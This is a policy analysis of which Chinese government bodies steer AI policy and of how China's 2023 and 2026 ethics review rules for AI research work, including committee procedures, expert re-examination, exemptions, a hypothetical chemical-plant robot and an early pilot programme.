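In July 2023, Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, forecast that the ministry's profile in AI might rise. The ministry had co-signed the cyberspace regulator's 2021 road map for algorithms, but not the binding rules that followed on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. Sheehan cited the reorganization and regulators' shift in focus from online content to the underlying technology. A draft rule on generative AI, for example, already set requirements for training data. Because the cyberspace regulator's expertise was in controlling content, this shift made its lead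 look less secure.

Regulation moved in the direction Sheehan had predicted, but the cyberspace regulator kept its lead by broadening its own work. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which he wrote after the US–China summit of May 2026, describes how the regulator and its subordinate bodies had spent about two years taking up AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 two of those bodies published a safety framework that gives much space to extreme risks, including loss of human control. Within the government, only the ministry had previously addressed that subject. The cyberspace regulator also runs compulsory registration and testing of models before release. Sheehan writes that the ministry has been less involved in domestic regulation since 2023 and that its influence there is now "largely indirect".

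The industry ministry leads on industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the cyberspace regulator's rules, and its think tank and standards bodies do much of the technical work for those rules. It also led the ten agencies that issued the 2026 measures on AI ethics review (Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*).

The NDRC has taken over most of the coordinating work that the State Council gave the science ministry in 2017. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments. Nobody announced this, and he could not confirm how it works, but there is some public evidence for it. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations, and it leads the State Council's 2025 "AI+" programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The 2023 reform had also strengthened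 the NDRC by placing a new National Data Administration under it. According to people Sheehan spoke to, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, an association of existing organizations launched in 2025, also comes under the NDRC.

The ministry's Promotion Office, the coordinator for the 2017 plan, therefore has a much stronger rival. The 2023 reform plan did not list the office among the bodies to be closed. Sheehan leaves it out of his written survey of the AI bureaucracy, and it is unclear whether it still does any work.

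The AI megaproject is more secure, because the ministry kept responsibility for the national megaprojects. The Central Commission now chooses major research projects and the ministry organizes them. Naughton and colleagues note that China generally classifies the details of its state-led technology drives, so outsiders will struggle to judge the results. They also quote Yang Hongshan of Renmin University, who names AI applications as a field where companies are already doing well and the state should protect that momentum. This is an argument for keeping state-led drives out of much of AI.

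The ministry still advises the leadership on where AI science is heading and funds large national projects. People in China told Sheehan that it is meant to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He is unsure how far the comparison holds, partly because the ministry is more directly involved in allocating money.

### Summits and talks with the United States

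China sent a vice minister from the ministry, the former AI scientist Wu Zhaohui, to the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. For the Paris summit of 2025 it chose Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier who oversees the industry ministry. The change is little evidence of the ministry's standing at home, because other factors could explain it. Sheehan suggests two, that the Paris meeting had a different emphasis and that China took it more seriously. China had also received an early invitation to send a leader to Paris, whereas its officials believed the British invitation had come at the last minute.

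Within the foreign ministry, the arms control department coordinates AI policy, but the department for North America led the Chinese side in talks on AI with American officials in 2024. The science ministry came second in the official list of participants, ahead of the NDRC and the cyberspace regulator.

The talks of 2026 grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng, a former head of the NDRC, met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York, and their teams discussed AI alongside economic questions (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next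 exchange to take place no later than November, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

None of these announcements mentions the science ministry, but they name few participants below the heads of delegation, so its officials may have attended. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). On 24 November a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still carried a note that the meeting was due that month. Sheehan expected the NDRC or the foreign ministry to lead China's side if He Lifeng did not. Sheehan recommended that American officials turn to the science ministry only on AI's scientific trajectory and long-term effects.

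## How ethics review of AI research works

An ethics review committee examines a research project before the work starts, and can demand changes or refuse it. Hospitals have long reviewed trials on patients this way. In China the same procedure now applies to some AI projects. The science ministry led the work on the general rules, and the industry ministry led the work on more specific ones.

### From a draft to two sets of rules

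In July 2021 the ministry called for ethics committees in draft guidelines. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions), which made AI a priority alongside the life sciences and medicine. 王飞 (2023), who studied Germany's ethics committees for lessons China could use, wrote that scholars and officials had still not worked out who should set up a committee, how it should operate and who should supervise it.

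The ministry and nine other bodies answered most of these questions in the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 measures), in force since 1 December 2023. The Central Commission, which ranks above the ministry, approved the text. The co-signers included the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Its signature suggests that the military accepted the rules, but no article explains how they apply to military projects.

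The industry ministry and nine other departments announced a second set of measures, the 2026 AI measures, on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The cyberspace regulator had not signed the 2023 measures, but its Party office was among the bodies that produced the draft of the 2026 measures, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

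### The 2023 measures step by step

Article 2 covers research on people, including research that uses their personal data, and research on animals. It also covers projects that involve neither but could pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The article can therefore apply to an AI project because of the personal data it uses or because of its possible effects. Researchers first assess the project themselves, using a method drawn up by their institution's ethics committee. If the project falls under the article, the project leader applies for review.

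Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are each responsible for reviewing their own work. Under Article 4, an institution active in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research involves an "ethically sensitive" field, a phrase the drafters did not define. Other institutions may set up a committee if they need one, and an institution without one must ask another institution's committee to do the review.

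A committee has at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. They must include specialists in the relevant science, ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. The measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so a committee could meet the rule with one or two even if the rest are employees. The institution pays for the committee and must protect its independence.

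The committee considers whether a project has scientific and social value, whether its benefits justify its risks, and whether its emergency plan would work. For AI projects, it also checks that data handling follows national rules and that the algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. At least five members must attend, and at least two-thirds of those present must agree. The committee can approve the project, approve it subject to changes, ask to review it again after changes, or reject it. It normally has 30 days to decide, and an applicant who disagrees can appeal only to the same committee.

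Two members can handle a project on their own if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a medical check-up. If either has doubts or they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting.

After approving a project, the committee checks it again at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Within 30 days of setting up its committee, the institution must register it on the ministry's national platform. The institution must also report on the committee's work by 31 March each year.

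A short list of projects needs a second review, organised by government, which the measures call expert re-examination. Three of the seven entries on the 2023 list concern AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

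The other four are biomedical, such as research that alters the genes of human embryos.

For a listed project, the provincial authority or the government department in charge of the sector appoints at least five experts, none of them from the committee that passed the project. They check whether the committee followed the rules and whether it judged the risks reasonably. Under Article 29, they must also take account of the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which allows them to accept a risk because China needs the technology. Two-thirds of the whole group must agree, normally within 30 days.

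The offences in Article 47 include faking an approval, starting without one and going beyond what the committee allowed. The article sets no fines, and the authority with jurisdiction punishes offenders under other laws and regulations. The institution must investigate first, although anyone may complain to the authorities. For publicly funded projects, the body managing the grant organises the investigation.

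### What the 2026 AI measures changed

Several features that commentators associate with the 2026 AI measures were already in the 2023 text. The table shows what the drafters kept and what they changed, based on the Chinese text of the 2026 measures.

| Feature | 2023 measures | 2026 AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer if the institution has no committee | Another institution's committee | A service centre |
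| First decision | Normally 30 days | The same |
| Appeal | No deadline | File within 3 working days; new decision within 7 if the grounds are sufficient |
| Follow-up | Within 12 months, or 6 for listed projects | The same |
| Emergency review | 72 hours, including any re-examination | 72 hours, with 36 for the first review of a listed project |
| AI projects on the list | Three categories | The same three |
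| Who draws up the list | The ministry | The industry ministry and the ministry, with other departments |

The service centres are the main new institution. Provincial authorities or central departments can set them up within existing organisations. The centres review projects for others, train staff and give advice. They can also carry out re-examinations, but a centre may not re-examine a project it reviewed initially. The 2023 measures had only proposed exploring such centres. A small company may find it easier to hire a centre than to recruit seven members for its own committee.

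Reviewers now have six criteria: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, traceable responsibility, and privacy. Five of them closely match basic requirements in the governance committee's 2021 norms, which are a likely source, although the measures do not cite them. The questions under each criterion are more specific than in 2023. Under fairness, for example, reviewers ask how the developer chose the training data and whether the system could lead to "algorithmic exploitation". Under controllability, they ask whether a user can direct the system and intervene in its operation. Under responsibility, they ask whether the logs are detailed enough to trace what happened.

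Article 9 of the 2026 AI measures requires organisations to set up an ethics committee "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which limits the duty to ethically sensitive research, and Article 12 provides for institutions that have no committee. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the duty when it writes that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set up a committee. CSET is closer when it says the draft requires organisations to "set up or outsource" one. A project needs review only if it might pose ethical risks, so a company working on faster matrix multiplication, for example, could probably avoid review.

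Geopolitechs also says that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with regulators, but no article of the 2026 AI measures contains this requirement. Geopolitechs makes a smaller error in translating Article 16. It writes "approval after modification", but the Chinese text calls for a new review after modification. A developer relying on the translation could start work before that review.

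### When re-examination can fall away

Under Article 26, a listed project may skip re-examination if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under rules such as those on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if those rules include an ethics check. The 2023 measures had a similar exemption, which mentioned administrative approval and "other" supervision. The newer article names registration and filing, which are usually lighter than approval.

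The exemption could cover much of the second listed category, systems able to mobilise public opinion. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain that recommendation and synthetic-media services with that ability already have to file their algorithms with the authorities. If officials accept the filing as a check on ethics, a service with hundreds of millions of users could avoid a second ethics review that a small robotics firm must undergo. The article does not specify who decides whether a filing is good enough.

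One reasonable argument for the exemption is that, without it, two sets of officials might ask a company the same questions. The industry ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. But ethics review is meant to start before development, while filing usually comes when a service is nearly ready for users and a problem in the training data costs more to fix.

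### A robot in a chemical plant

Suppose a private company is developing a robot that patrols a chemical plant and shuts valves on its own when it detects a leak. A wrong decision could injure workers, so the project leader has to apply for ethics review. The company may decide that the research is not ethically sensitive and that it doesn't need its own committee, but it must then commission a service centre to do the review.

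The application describes how the algorithms work, where the data came from, how the company will test the robot and who will use it. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethical rules. The reviewers decide whether the application is complete and which procedure to use.

At the meeting, the committee would probably spend most of its time on controllability, including whether the robot still recognises a leak in thick smoke and whether an operator can override it. The measures set no error rate above which the committee must refuse, so two committees could reasonably reach different decisions on the same robot. The 2026 text also sets no voting rule, so the two-thirds majority from 2023 applies.

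On 30 November 2026 the ministry published guidelines on robot research that cover such cases. The AI subcommittee of the National Ethics Committee drafted them, as the state broadcaster reported in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). The guidelines say people must be able to pause, adjust or stop a robot. If a robot is highly autonomous and keeps learning, developers should set out what it may decide by itself and when a person has to confirm an action. For the company, that could mean letting the robot close a single valve by itself but requiring an operator to confirm before it shuts down the whole plant.

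The committee also decides whether the robot is on the list for re-examination. A chemical plant is clearly a setting with safety risks, but neither set of measures defines "highly autonomous". If an operator has to confirm every shutdown, the committee could decide that the robot is not highly autonomous and does not need re-examination. No government expert would then see the project unless someone complained or an inspector asked about it.

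If the committee decides that the robot is on the list, the company applies to the provincial authority. A company owned by the central government would apply to the responsible department in Beijing instead. The Article 26 exemption would probably not apply, because the rules it refers to deal mainly with online services. The experts have 30 days, so the two reviews take about two months if nobody extends a deadline. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

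The company registers the approved project within 30 days, and the committee checks it at least every six months. If the engineers later let the robot learn from its work in the plant and this changes the risk significantly, the company must go through both reviews again. But the project leader, who also has a product to finish, is responsible for noticing and reporting the change.

### Two ministries in charge

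Under Article 29 of the 2026 AI measures, the science ministry coordinates and guides ethics supervision across all the sciences, while the industry ministry is responsible for AI ethics, working with other departments. The industry ministry also leads on interpreting the 2026 measures, and the science ministry interprets the 2023 measures. An AI company would therefore ask the industry ministry about the six criteria, but the science ministry about the size of its ethics committee, which the 2023 measures cover.

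The ministry still has a substantive role. It runs the registration platform and helps draw up the list, though it must share the AI records with other departments. The 2026 AI measures also rely on the 2023 text for much of their procedure, including how committees are made up and how re-examinations are conducted. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes an expert, Wei Yiming, who calls the new measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system. The robot guidelines show that the ministry still issues guidance on AI itself, in a field where the industry ministry is supposed to lead.

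The industry ministry has a conflict of interest because it also promotes the AI industry, which gives it reason to keep review quick and cheap. However, it knows the companies and can send them to service centres, which may make review more practical. The science ministry has a similar conflict when it reviews the ethics of research it wants to succeed.

### How well the design holds up

Geopolitechs compares the system to the continuous supervision of medicines. The follow-up checks are similar, but the comparison is misleading about who gives approval. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, whereas most AI projects under these rules need only the approval of a committee that the developer appointed and pays for. That committee also decides whether the project goes to the government's experts, hears appeals against its own decisions and monitors the work afterwards.

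Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told 中国科学报 for *AI与伦理* (2026) that institutions' ethics committees also vary widely in competence. He recommended hiring independent advisers where members lack the relevant expertise. Liu was speaking about medicine, where ethics review is well established. Committees at AI companies are newer and may well have more trouble.

For penalties, the 2026 AI measures refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The first three deal mainly with networks and data, so a company that skipped ethics review but handled its data properly would probably face action under the law on scientific progress. Neither set of measures specifies a penalty for any particular offence, so companies have only a vague idea of what they risk.

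Still, self-review has advantages. The developer's own specialists understand the system better than most officials could, and they can ask for changes early, when they are easier to make. If officials had to approve every AI project, they would either cause long delays or approve most applications with little scrutiny. The list is meant to reserve their attention for the few projects with the highest risks. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, 周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024) identify the list and the re-examination by experts as strengths of the 2023 measures. The industry ministry says companies are short of standards and tools, which the service centres could help to provide.

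Much of this case depends on committees being willing to send doubtful projects to the experts. An institution has little reason to volunteer for a second review that could take another month. Random checks of projects that committees left off the list would show how often they fail to refer doubtful ones, but neither text requires such checks.

### Is anyone using it?

No public figures appear to exist on how many AI ethics committees have registered, how many projects they have refused or how many listed projects have gone to re-examination. No company is publicly known to have been punished under either set of measures for skipping an AI ethics review. The ministry should have some of these numbers, because institutions must register their committees and report on them every year. A company could keep a refusal private, so the lack of known refusals does not prove that committees approve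 everything.

A trial that the industry ministry announced on 9 May 2026 is the most likely source of evidence on how ethics review works in practice. It covers provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI in industry (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). Each province was to nominate one or two cities to take part from 1 June to 30 November, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The cities were to test the review procedure on real AI projects, send organisations without a committee to local centres, and turn what worked into technical standards. The ministry also wanted a database of risk cases.

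Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects during the six-month trial. The target was low, probably because officials expected few such projects or knew that the provinces had little experience with them. SESEC says that regions that do well will receive publicity and preferential funding, which gives cities a reason to report success. A city that ran the trial properly but refused several projects might look less successful than one that approved them all.

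On 26 August the vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that "multiple cities" were being organised to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The article gives no figures for the cities involved or the projects reviewed. The trial ended on 30 November and the cities must now send summary reports to the industry ministry, but no results appear to have been published.
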